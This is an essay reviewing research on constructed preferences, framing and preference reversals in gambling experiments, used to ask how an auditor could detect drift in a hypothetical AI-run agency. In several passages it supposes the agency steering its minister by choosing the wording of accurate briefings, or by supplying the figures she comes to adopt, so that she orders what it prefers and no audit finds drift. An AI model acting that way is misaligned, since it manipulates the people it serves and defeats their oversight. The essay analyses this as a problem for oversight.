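# Constructed preferences, framing effects and the search for a principal's real wish

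## What drift is measured against, and why framing threatens it

A constructed preference is a ranking of options that a person forms while answering a question about them, based on whatever the question makes prominent. An underlying preference is a ranking the person holds before anyone asks. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence that people often construct their preferences when answering difficult or unfamiliar questions. Many people rank the same options differently if an experimenter rewords the question without changing the facts, or asks for a price instead of a choice.

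This complicates the common hope that AI systems will do what the people directing them want. In an AI-run organization, which could be a firm, agency or force, AI systems do most of the work, including writing the reports that the person in charge reads. She will want to know about drift, a growing gap between what the organization does and what she wants. Checking for drift requires a baseline, a statement of what she wants that can be compared with the organization's conduct. But if she forms her wants partly from the reports, the organization has helped write the baseline, and there may be no earlier version to go back to.

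### The minister's two briefings

A health minister faces an outbreak that will kill 600 people if the government does nothing. She is the principal of an AI-run agency, which means that it acts on her behalf and she has the authority to direct it. Before deciding anything, she reads the agency's briefing on the facts and options. This briefing offers a sure programme that will save 200 people and a risky programme that has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

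The agency could have written the same forecasts in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people will die; under the risky one, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Both versions are accurate, and subtracting from 600 converts one into the other, but the wording may well decide which programme people choose. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) describes the experiment from which these figures come. Most respondents took the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and most took the risky one when they read about deaths.

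Suppose the minister reacts as those respondents did. She reads the "saved" briefing and orders the sure programme, which the agency carries out. An auditor who takes her order as the baseline finds no drift. If the agency had sent the other briefing, she would have ordered the risky programme, and running the sure one would have meant disobeying her. So an agency that preferred one programme could get it without disobeying her, by choosing the wording that would lead her to order it.

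The minister is imaginary, but governments already use AI on the documents that decision-makers read. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as the work of AI alone. Ellis also expects AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft key judgments, the conclusions that head an intelligence assessment. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. In Britain, the Department for Business and Trade uses its own AI tool for tasks that include checking the quality of ministerial submissions, the papers on which ministers decide, according to its *From Redbox to Assist* (2026). People still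 run both bodies, so neither is an AI-run organization in the full sense.

Plain error is one danger in such documents. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military had begun making plans in response. Checking such a report against the facts can reveal the mistake, and the UK Ministry of Defence relies on individual staff to check AI output in this way, as *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November. But staff who checked the minister's briefing would pass either version, because every figure in both is correct.

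### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

A frame is one of several ways of describing the same options. In equivalence framing, the description changes while the facts stay logically the same, as with lives saved and lives lost. Under Kahneman and Tversky's practical test, two versions are equivalent if people recognize them as equivalent when they see them side by side. In emphasis framing, the writer chooses which true facts to stress or leave out, so the reader's information changes too. For example, the agency might mention or omit that the sure programme closes schools for a month.

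Equivalence framing threatens the idea of a fixed wish more directly. A minister who turns against the sure programme after learning about the schools may have wanted few deaths and open schools all along, and applied those wishes to new information. That explanation does not seem to fit a minister who changes her mind when "200 saved" is reworded as "400 dead", because both phrases describe the same outcome.

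Emphasis is probably the more common problem in practice, because no briefing has room for everything. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) ran 63 United Nations documents through four ways of using language models to analyse them. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, although the choice shapes the evidence a government will act on. An agency cannot avoid emphasis altogether, but the remedy for a slanted selection is clear in outline: give the minister the missing facts. That remedy is not available for equivalence framing, because no facts are missing.

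### Two invariance principles

Here, a preference is a ranking of options. Economists usually require the ranking to be complete, so that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They also require it to be transitive, so that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out the ranking. For example, the minister could choose between the programmes, name the largest budget she would approve for each, or give each a mark out of ten.

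The theory also assumes that preferences don't depend on the wording of a question or the method of asking it. The psychologist Slovic set out this assumption as two principles in the 1995 review article *The Construction of Preference*. In what follows, S stands for the sure programme, R for the risky one, and S ≻ R for "the minister prefers S to R".

- **Description invariance**: preference should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the person reads. For any two equivalent frames f and g, S ≻ R under f if and only if S ≻ R under g.
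- **Procedure invariance**: preference should not depend on which of several equivalent elicitation procedures the person goes through. If price(S) is the most that the minister would pay for S, then S ≻ R if and only if price(S) > price(R).

Weighing satisfies the second principle, because two parcels come out in the same order whether a clerk puts them on opposite pans of a balance or weighs them one at a time on a scale. Slovic used this comparison to show how oddly preferences behave. People will choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the one they turned down, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

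Where either principle fails, nobody can represent the person's answers as maximizing utility, which means picking whichever option scores highest on a single scale of value. This is a practical problem for the auditor as well as a technical one for economists, because a natural measure of drift would be the shortfall in value to the minister, U(the option she ranks highest) − U(what the agency did). If the agency runs S, the shortfall is zero when the auditor derives U from the minister's answer to the "saved" briefing, and greater than zero when the auditor derives it from her answer to the "lost" briefing.

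### What an answer reports

How much the auditor should worry depends on what the minister is reporting when she answers. In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler distinguished the possibilities using a well-known exchange among three baseball umpires, which Slovic quotes at the start of the review.

One umpire says, "I call them as I see them." On this account, values exist the way body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The minister has an underlying preference, and at least one of her two answers misreports it. The baseline is real, and the difficulty is in measuring it.

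Another umpire claims to "call them as they are". On this view, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table, so framing should have very little effect. Someone who knows that seven eights are fifty-six gives the same answer when asked for eight sevens. If the minister's answers do flip, a defender of this view has to say that she misread one of the briefings or that the briefings differed in substance.

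The remaining umpire tells the other two, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, the minister has no ranking of the two programmes until she answers, so there is nothing for her answer to match or miss. Tversky and Thaler thought this account best fitted the research they had reviewed. Slovic's own statement of it covers only options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes or surgical treatments. The choice between outbreak programmes seems to qualify, but a preference for being well over being ill presumably does not. Constructed preferences are not random, because people build them using strategies, such as starting from a prominent number and adjusting it, or going by whichever feature of the options matters most to them.

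If people do construct such preferences as they answer, whoever writes the briefing helps construct them. Slovic reports a similar argument about doctors by the philosopher MacLean. In "shared decision making", the doctor supplies information and advice, and the patient is mainly responsible for deciding. This is meant to respect the patient's autonomy and protect the doctor against the charge of imposing a treatment. MacLean objected that a doctor who informs the patient, frames the options and elicits the reply is helping to construct the preference, so the usual rationale no longer holds. He thought doctors should do this consciously and without domination, through a much more interactive process than the normal one, but he offered no simple rules for it.

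Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic drew a more optimistic conclusion in 1993, writing about surveys that ask what people would pay for an environmental improvement such as protecting a wetland. They advised survey designers to work as architects, who build a defensible statement of value, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one. This advice is awkward for the minister's agency, because the agency would be building the statement that the auditor will use to judge its conduct.

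### The argument in four premises

The worry can now take the form of an argument:

1. Drift is a gap between what an organization does and what its principal wants.
2. That gap is well defined only if what the principal wants is the same under every equivalent briefing.
3. Principals give different answers to equivalent briefings and under equivalent elicitation procedures.
4. None of the differing answers has a better claim than the others to be the principal's real wish.

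Conclusion: where premises 3 and 4 both hold, drift has no fixed baseline.

The word "where" limits the problem to some choices. A minister might have no settled wish between the sure programme and the risky one, but still prefer either to doing nothing, however the options are worded. An agency that did nothing would then have drifted by any measure.

Premise 1 would fail if drift were better understood as departure from something other than what someone wants. Drift could instead be measured against the minister's signed orders and the agency's founding statute, which presumably exists. An auditor could compare the agency's conduct with those texts without asking what the minister would have said if she had been given a different briefing. Another candidate is the welfare of the public, which does not vary with the wording of her briefing.

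Premise 2 would fail if a wish that shifts with the wording could still serve as a usable baseline. The minister and the agency might agree in advance on a standard way to describe options, and count her answer to that description as what she wants. Kahneman and Tversky considered this remedy, which they called a canonical representation, and noted that it is hard to choose one in matters of health, where the standard description could count all deaths, all deaths from disease, or only deaths from the disease in question. Alternatively, the baseline could be incomplete. The psychologist David Krantz, in a passage that Slovic quotes, suggested that a person's ordering of options may be only partial, because people have many goals and no common measure for them. An auditor could use a partial ordering to judge some of the agency's conduct, but would have to leave the rest open.

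Premise 3 is a claim about behaviour, and further experiments could overturn it. People's answers might vary as much when they read the same briefing twice, in which case the wording would not explain the variation. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so the two briefings would not be equivalent to them. Or the effect might be real among experimental volunteers but absent in ministers, who have experience, staff and something at stake. Conditions can matter. Slovic cites two studies that finally eliminated preference reversals, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

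The lack of an obvious tie-breaker supports Premise 4. When choices and prices conflict, Slovic warns against assuming that the choice shows the true preference and that all the bias lies in the price. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who saw their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled, and that even after rereading the problems they wanted both to keep their answers and to be consistent. Defeating the premise would require a reason to trust one answer over the others. The trusted answer might be the one the minister settles on after reading both briefings together and taking her time, or the one that a sound formal method recovers from the whole pattern of her choices. A philosophical argument might also defeat the premise by showing that a single underlying preference explains both of her answers better than the supposition that she had none.

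## Laboratory experiments on choosing and pricing

Most of the early evidence for the part of premise 3 about methods of asking comes from experiments with gambles. An experimenter can describe a gamble completely in one line, whereas a minister's programmes have side effects that nobody has written down. So people who change their answer about a gamble have not learned anything new about it.

### One pair of bets

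In 1968 two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute reported that the odds mostly governed people's choices between gambles, while the sums of money mostly governed the prices people put on them. If that was right, it should be possible to build two bets such that the same person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave this example:

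- **P bet**: a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1
- **$ bet**: a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2

A bet's expected value is its average payout over many plays. For the P bet this is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and for the $ bet it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. A cautious person might sensibly prefer the P bet, and a bolder person the $ bet. But choosing the P bet and then demanding more money for the $ bet is inconsistent with standard theory. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that many people would do this, and that few would make the opposite reversal.

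### Three experiments with students

In three experiments, students first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced every bet separately. The percentages below are calculated from the reported proportions.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Payment | Price requested | Priced the $ bet higher after choosing the P bet | Priced the P bet higher after choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
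| 1 | 173 | Fee for taking part | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 of 74 | Hourly wage | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Winnings from the bets | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students (73%) priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet. Indifference between the bets, which could have led students to choose more or less at random, does not explain these reversals. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and choices of the P bet averaged 3.10 when the student's prices later reversed them and 3.06 when the prices agreed with them.

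Reversals were less common in the second experiment, where students named buying prices. People ask for more when selling a bet than they offer when buying it, which raises the selling price of the $ bet in particular. Lichtenstein and Slovic also note that some reversals with buying prices are consistent with expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, because paying for a bet changes what the buyer ends up with if it wins or loses. This reasoning does not apply to selling prices, which produced more reversals.

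The third experiment had 14 students. Each chose three times from each of six pairs, and before the final choice the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. To price a bet, he named the lowest sum he would accept for it, and a roulette wheel then generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet at the offered amount; otherwise he played it. Under this procedure a seller does best to state his true price, because overstating it may lose him an offer he would have liked and understating it may make him sell for too little. Six students still made the predicted reversal every time they had chosen a P bet, and another five made it sometimes.

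The experimenter then interviewed those 11 students and tried to persuade them to change their answers, if necessary by describing a "money pump". Suppose a student chose the P bet but priced it at 400 points and the $ bet at 700. The experimenter sells him the $ bet for 700 points, lets him swap it for the P bet he says he prefers, and buys the P bet back for 400. The student has lost 300 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

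### Gamblers in Las Vegas

Students playing for a few dollars may not think hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens Casino. A professional dealer ran the game, and the players bet their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972; published as a journal article in 1973) analyses 53 complete games by 44 players, seven of whom worked as dealers in the city. Each player bought 250 chips, worth 5 cents each in 32 games, 10 cents in 18 and 25 cents in three. Slovic later gave the value as 25 cents, which overstates the usual stakes. Players' results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75.

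Among bets with a positive expected value, players chose the P bet 229 times and then put a higher price on the $ bet in 185 of those cases (81%). When they chose the $ bet, they put a higher price on the P bet in only 25 of 255 cases (10%). The effect persisted even though the players worked with odds professionally and were betting real money.

The game also included losing bets, made by swapping the wins and losses in the attractive ones. For example, one P bet had an 11/12 chance of losing 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of winning 24. The $ bet paired with it had a 2/12 chance of losing 79 and a 10/12 chance of winning 5. Players named the most they would pay to avoid each bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that people who chose the $ bet would still pay more to avoid it, because the large loss would dominate the price. This happened in 85 of 112 cases (76%), while the opposite reversal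 happened in 46 of 236 (20%).

These results answer the objection that, in the earlier ones, people may overprice attractive bets because they think haggling will help or because a high price makes them likelier to get to play. Either habit would have worked against the predicted reversal with losing bets. One weakness is that the analysis leaves out 182 of the 530 pairs of responses to losing bets, mostly because the player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other, and the theory made no prediction about that pattern.

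### The economists' test

Reversals threatened economics more than psychology, since economists infer what people want from what they choose and what they will pay. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, which reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 objections and possible artefacts, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Among other controls, they let people say they were indifferent, varied the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions.

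The main issue was that most of the earlier students had gambled with imaginary payoffs, and those who played for real had not known how their points would convert into dollars. Grether and Plott paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for real money. They paid out on one decision, drawn at random at the end, so that nobody's attitude to risk could shift as winnings built up. When people chose the P bet, their choice conflicted with their prices 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% in the real-money group. In another experiment, they avoided the language of selling, which might prompt people to bargain out of habit, and asked for the exact sum that would leave a person indifferent between the money and the bet. The rate of conflict hardly changed.

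Grether and Plott concluded that the effect had survived and that incentives had strengthened it, but the second conclusion is doubtful. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, recalculated their results and found that predicted reversals fell slightly with incentives, from 29% to 26% of all choices. The rate among P-bet choices rose largely because fewer people with real incentives chose the P bet. As a share of the cases in which a person priced the relevant bet higher, predicted reversals fell from 39% to 32% and opposite reversals rose from 22% to 46%. There were still about three times as many predicted reversals as opposite ones in the group playing for money. Estimating how much of that gap random error could produce requires a separate statistical analysis.

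Later economists raised the stakes, put cash on each participant's desk and told people the expected values. Reversals became less frequent in some of these experiments but stayed common. Glenn Harrison objected in 1994 that inconsistency cost people only about 0.6 cents per decision, allowing for the small chance that any given decision would count. Braga replies that nobody can observe this cost, because calculating it requires knowing what the bet is really worth to the person. Harrison also found that reversals fell from 45% of choices to 10% when the P bet's expected value was a dollar higher than the $ bet's. Braga finds this unsurprising, since a dollar was between 26% and 79% of what the $ bets were worth. Still, Harrison's result suggests a limit on premise 3. The method of asking matters most when the options are close, so an auditor may have little need to worry about it when one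 programme is much better than the other.

### What a reversal implies

With ≻ standing for preference as before, write ~ for indifference, and C(P) and C($) for the two prices. A person who makes the predicted reversal has shown that P ≻ $ and that C($) > C(P). If pricing and choosing measure the same preference, each price should be exactly as good as the bet it belongs to, so that $ ~ C($) and P ~ C(P). Assuming that people prefer more money to less, this gives:

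P ≻ $ ~ C($) ≻ C(P) ~ P

Anyone with transitive preferences would then have to prefer the P bet to itself, which is impossible. So either the person's preferences are intransitive, or procedure invariance fails and at least one price does not match the person's choices.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out how to tell these explanations apart in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). Some economists had shown that the random-offer procedure for selling bets may not reveal a person's true price if the person violates certain axioms of expected utility theory. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman therefore used prices only to rank the bets, so the exact figures did not affect anyone's payment.

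They then added a sure sum of money, X, fixed in advance, and asked people to choose between X and each bet. The useful cases are reversals in which X happens to lie between the two prices, so that C($) > X > C(P). Slovic sets out the logic, which gives four possible diagnoses for a person who chose the P bet over the $ bet:

| Choice between the $ bet and X | Choice between the P bet and X | Diagnosis |
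|---|---|---|
| $ bet | X | Circular preferences |
| X | X | The $ bet is overpriced |
| $ bet | P bet | The P bet is underpriced |
| X | P bet | Both bets are mispriced |

A person who prices the $ bet at $7 but prefers a sure $5 to playing it has overpriced it, judged by her own choices. People reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. About 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences, and the rest violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total.

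Circular preferences may matter more than this split suggests. Braga describes experiments by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden in which 576 people chose between bets without pricing them. The circle that corresponds to the predicted reversal appeared in 13.9% of 1,856 sets of choices, and the opposite circle in 2.9%. Regret could explain this, if people enjoy a win less when the bet they turned down would have paid more. But circles became less common when the experimenters displayed the bets separately, which made it harder to compare the payoffs for each possible draw.

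If the minister's preferences were circular but stable, she would give the same answer whenever the agency offered her the same two programmes, and her auditor could at least check the agency's conduct against that answer. Premise 3 requires a failure of invariance, where she gives conflicting answers about the same two programmes depending on whether the agency asks for a choice or a budget. The 1990 experiment is evidence that such failures cause most reversals between gambles.

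### Why prices favour the large prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the overpricing by anchoring. Someone pricing the $ bet has to answer in dollars, so she starts from the $16 prize and then lowers it to allow for the poor odds and the possible loss. She does this crudely, because it is hard to convert a probability into dollars. Some students subtracted a constant. Others multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and ignored the loss, which gives 0.33 × $16 = $5.28 for the $ bet and 0.99 × $4 = $3.96 for the P bet, although the two expected values differ by only a cent. The price of the P bet starts at $4 and needs almost no adjustment, so there is little room for such mistakes. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the $ bets and 7 cents below it for the P bets.

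People choosing between bets have no such starting point. They can compare the odds and prizes directly, and many pick the bet with the better odds. One student recalled, "I picked the bet which was more sure to produce some points." He said he valued the $ bet differently when he saw it alone because he was no longer comparing it with anything.

In 1990 Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky generalized this into scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. They suggested that this happens because translating from one scale to another takes effort and introduces error, and because a request for an answer in dollars draws attention to dollars. If they were right, reversals should become less common when the prizes are not money. When they replaced some of the cash prizes with things like a week's pass to the local cinemas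 or a dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%.

The idea also predicts reversals where there is no risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a straight choice, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one, and more than half reversed their preference between the two tasks.

An example closer to the minister's work suggests that scale compatibility cannot be the whole explanation. In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and Programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents chose X, which saves more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one cost missing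 and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Anyone who filled in less than $55 million for X should prefer Y at the stated costs, and by this test only 4% preferred X.

The missing figure was always a cost in dollars, so scale compatibility could explain this result. But Gregory Fischer and Scott Hawkins later found the same kind of gap when the missing figure belonged to the feature they considered more important, where scale compatibility predicts the opposite. Another explanation is that choosing encourages people to go by the most important feature, which is easy to do and to justify, while filling in a number forces them to work out a trade-off.

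Braga is wary of these results because nothing depended on the answers and some questions were unclear. Respondents who had to make the road programmes "equivalent" may have simply equalized the cost per life. Programme Y saves 30 lives at $400,000 each, and at that rate the 100 lives saved by X would cost $40 million, an answer that counts as a preference for Y. The researchers may therefore have mistaken some respondents' arithmetic for a preference. An official who asks a minister to fill in a budget could make the same mistake.

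### From biased prices to constructed preferences

Lichtenstein and Slovic at first took the reversals to show that clumsy pricing distorts a gambler's real values. In the casino report, they wrote that a person under strain resorts to "judgmental strategies that do an injustice to his underlying system of values". They described the prices as systematically biased and hoped that research on such biases would lead to better decision aids. By 1995 Slovic was presenting the same reversals as part of the evidence that people construct their preferences while answering.

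Reversals between gambles do not prove that preferences are constructed. Someone with definite values who was bad at turning odds into dollars would also overprice $ bets. The case for construction is stronger if choosing depends on shortcuts too, because then no method of asking directly reveals a person's values. The second student experiment in 1971, which used 49 pairs of bets, found an early sign of this. The amounts that people could lose strongly affected which bet they chose but had no differential effect on their prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices (a correlation of 0.55) but not choices (−0.03). Neither procedure would fully reflect the values of someone who cares about both gains and losses.

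This supports premise 4 but does not settle it, because one imperfect method may still be better than the other. With gambles, there is some reason to trust choices more than prices. People are usually cautious when they choose between a bet and a sure sum, yet they often price $ bets above expected value, as if they enjoyed risk. It would be odd to call the high price the real preference and the caution a mistake. In the road-safety problem it is harder to say which answer is the mistake, since putting lives first and weighing lives against cost are both respectable ways to decide.

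### Markets that reduced reversals

If reversals are mistakes, people might stop making them with practice. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu tested this in 1990 with a real money pump, forcing people whose prices and choices conflicted to make trades that lost them money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) recount in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that people soon learned to give answers nobody could exploit, and did the same with new pairs of bets. Todd Cherry and colleagues later found that this learning extended even to hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly became consistent by lowering their price for the $ bet rather than by starting to choose it, which is some further evidence that the price had been the mistake.

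Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used a gentler method. People sold their bets in a second-price auction, where the seller who asks least makes the sale and receives the second-lowest asking price. The usual reversals appeared in the first round. After five repetitions with immediate feedback, bids were generally consistent with choices, and predicted reversals were no more common than opposite ones. People who priced bets on their own, against random offers, began with similar results but did not reach the same outcome by the fifth repetition, so repetition without a market did not have the same effect. Slovic credited this study and one other with eliminating reversals, but Loomes and colleagues describe a smaller asymmetry and, to a lesser extent, a lower frequency, and Collins and James (2015) also report a reduced incidence.

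Plott, who had set out to discredit reversals in 1979, argued from market experiments in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but may not express them well in an unfamiliar task. With incentives, practice and feedback, he thought, they find out what they want and the anomalies fade. This view, now called the discovered-preference hypothesis, is close to that of the umpire who calls them as he sees them, but adds that people come to see their preferences more accurately. If Plott is right, premise 4 fails for experienced people, because the answer a person settles on after practice has a better claim than her first answer.

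There is another explanation for the drop in reversals in the auctions. The price in a second-price selling auction comes from the low end of what people ask. People who are unsure what a bet is worth to them may move their asking prices towards the last price they saw, even though it contains no information about that value. The asking price for the $ bet has further to fall than the one for the P bet, so this movement would reduce reversals without anybody discovering a preference. Loomes and colleagues call this a shaping effect and note that asking prices in Cox and Grether's auctions did follow earlier market prices.

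They designed their own experiment to remove this downward pull. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven and ran auctions in which the median bid or asking price set the market price. The $ bet offered a 0.19 chance of £18 and the P bet a 0.81 chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and everyone chose between the two bets at the end. Going by selling prices, 49 people made the predicted reversal in round one and 42 in round six, while opposite reversals rose from 10 to 19. Going by buying prices, predicted reversals rose from 39 to 41 and opposite ones from 10 to 12. Practice shrank another anomaly, the gap between what people ask for a bet and what they will pay for it, but barely changed the total number of reversals.

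This is a serious problem for Plott's hypothesis but does not refute it. The hypothesis applies most clearly to market prices, and 33 groups were too few for a useful test of reversals in those prices. People also chose between the bets only once, so the experiment did not test whether practice would change their choices. But it does show that most of the inconsistency can remain after people answer the same question six times in a market, with feedback.

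Even a well-run auction corrects only the mistakes that cost someone money. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a buyer who bids £5 for it. If the market price is £4, she overpays and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £6, she doesn't buy the bet, so she loses no money and has no reason to think her bid was wrong.

### A principal who decides once

The minister's decision about the outbreak is very unlike the decisions people make in these markets. She will make it once and never see what the other programme would have done. If the budget she would approve for each programme conflicts with her choice between them, no trader will exploit the inconsistency, so she won't learn from losing money. She will eventually learn how many people died, but that won't tell her whether she had wanted to take that risk.

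Reversals may also be more likely when a bet is played only once. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, asked people to choose and price bets to be played once, 10 times or 100 times. The usual reversals appeared for single plays and were weaker for repeated ones. This makes sense because over 100 plays the odds and prizes combine into a fairly predictable total, whereas someone playing once has to decide how much a small chance of a large prize matters to her.

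Training might give a principal some of the benefit of a market without the losses. Cherry and Jason Shogren found in 2007 that people became more consistent after working through hypothetical examples of money pumps. She could do the same before taking office, and it would probably be worth an afternoon. But it would teach her to make her prices and choices agree, which she could do by adopting either ranking.

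Plott's hypothesis fits routine decisions better. A minister who approves hundreds of purchases a year gets plenty of practice, and her answers may well become stable. But in an AI-run agency, the agency would supply the costs and past prices she learned from. If she drifted towards those figures, as the auction traders seem to have done, her answers would become stable and consistent, and the auditor could easily mistake the agency's numbers for her own long-held view.

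## Repeated questions and the possibility of noise

The minister might read the same briefing on Monday and Thursday and order a different programme each time, so that her answers conflict without any change in wording. A defender of fixed wishes can say that most conflicting answers are like this, because people have underlying preferences and report them with random error, or noise. That would weaken premise 3 and undermine premise 4. The auditor could ask the minister many times and average her answers, and the average would have a better claim than any single answer to be her real wish.

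People sometimes give different answers when asked the same question again. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 study by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who offered people the same small gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. One gamble had a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that the experimenters varied. One player always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused.

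### What symmetric noise can produce

In a random-preference model, a person draws a ranking at random each time she answers, and some rankings are likelier than others. Let p be the chance that she draws one with the P bet above the $ bet. If she draws once when choosing between the bets and again, independently, when pricing them, then:

- the chance that she chooses the P bet and prices the $ bet higher is p × (1 − p)
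- the chance that she chooses the $ bet and prices the P bet higher is (1 − p) × p

The two kinds of reversal are equally likely whatever p is. If p is 0.8, each happens 16% of the time, so her two answers conflict nearly a third of the time. Simple noise of this kind can therefore produce many reversals, but it produces as many in one direction as in the other. The gamblers in Las Vegas made 185 reversals in the predicted direction and 25 in the opposite one.

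Noise can produce more reversals in one direction than the other if pricing is harder than choosing. Suppose a person who really prefers the P bet makes the wrong choice 5% of the time and puts her prices in the wrong order 30% of the time. She makes the predicted reversal with probability 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% and the opposite one with probability 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. For someone who prefers the $ bet, the two probabilities are swapped. Noise of this kind can therefore explain an excess of predicted reversals only if most people prefer the P bet, but the players in Las Vegas chose the $ bet slightly more often.

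Noise can also make preferences look circular when they are not. Loomes and Pogrebna describe someone who is equally likely to choose either bet and values both at the same sure sum on average, but is less certain about the value of the $ bet. When offered a somewhat larger sure sum, she still takes the $ bet 27% of the time but the P bet only 7%. The chance that she picks the $ bet over the money, the money over the P bet and the P bet over the $ bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 2.6%. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had found circles in almost the same proportion (13.9% to 2.9%). The close match is a coincidence, since the example is only an illustration, but the example shows that the lopsided result Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found does not prove that anyone's preferences were circular.

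Symmetric noise cannot explain why a person's median price would be lower for the bet she prefers than for the other one. If her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they cancel out when she answers repeatedly, so her median price should be higher for the bet she prefers.

### Two consistent and conflicting rankings

Loomes and Pogrebna tested this with 184 people at the University of Warwick. The P bet offered a 0.8 chance of £12 and the $ bet a 0.25 chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times, and also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times for each sum. A bet's value to someone, judged by her choices, is the sure sum at which she takes the bet about half the time.

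The same people valued each bet directly four times, by moving a slider up from zero to the sum they considered as good as the bet. The instructions did not mention prices, buying or selling, and the valuations came between blocks of choices about similar bets, which gave people ample opportunity to be consistent.

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values from repeated choices, only 13 people (7%) reversed their preference, 12 of them in the predicted direction. An earlier experiment with 101 people and a different pair of bets gave a similar result, with 10 reversals, nine of them in the predicted direction. But when they used each person's median direct valuation in the later experiment, 117 people made the predicted reversal and one made the opposite one. Of the 117, 102 had chosen the P bet all eight times. 85 people chose the P bet every time although their median value for the $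 bet was above £12, the most the P bet could pay.

These people were not answering the valuation questions carelessly. Those who put a high value on this $ bet nearly always put a high value on another $ bet too (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that people ranked in the same order on both bets). But the values people stated for this $ bet correlated only weakly with the values their own choices implied (0.17). On average, people stated £18.32 for the $ bet, while their choices implied £6.55. For the P bet, the figures were £8.87 and £8.18.

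So people seem to have one fairly stable way of choosing and another fairly stable way of valuing. An auditor who asked the minister the same questions many times might get two precise but conflicting averages. This strongly supports premise 3, at least for methods of asking. It also slightly supports premise 4, because reliability was the most obvious reason for trusting one method over the other, and both were reliable. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which answers show people's true preferences, though they use choices as their reference point because most decision theories do.

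### Answering in chances instead of money

Collins and James argue in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (2015) that noise may still explain a good deal once the bias towards the large prize is removed. They asked 60 people to value some bets in money, as in the older experiments. For other bets, they asked what probability of winning $80 people would accept in exchange.

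They compared the results with a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy. It starts from what two bets, A and B, have in common, which is the best bet that is no better than either of them in any respect. For a 0.70 chance of $12 and a 0.25 chance of $40, this is a 0.25 chance of $12. Let a be the expected utility that A adds to this common bet, and b the expected utility that B adds. In the version that Collins and James used, the chance of choosing A over B is

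a^α / (a^α + b^α)

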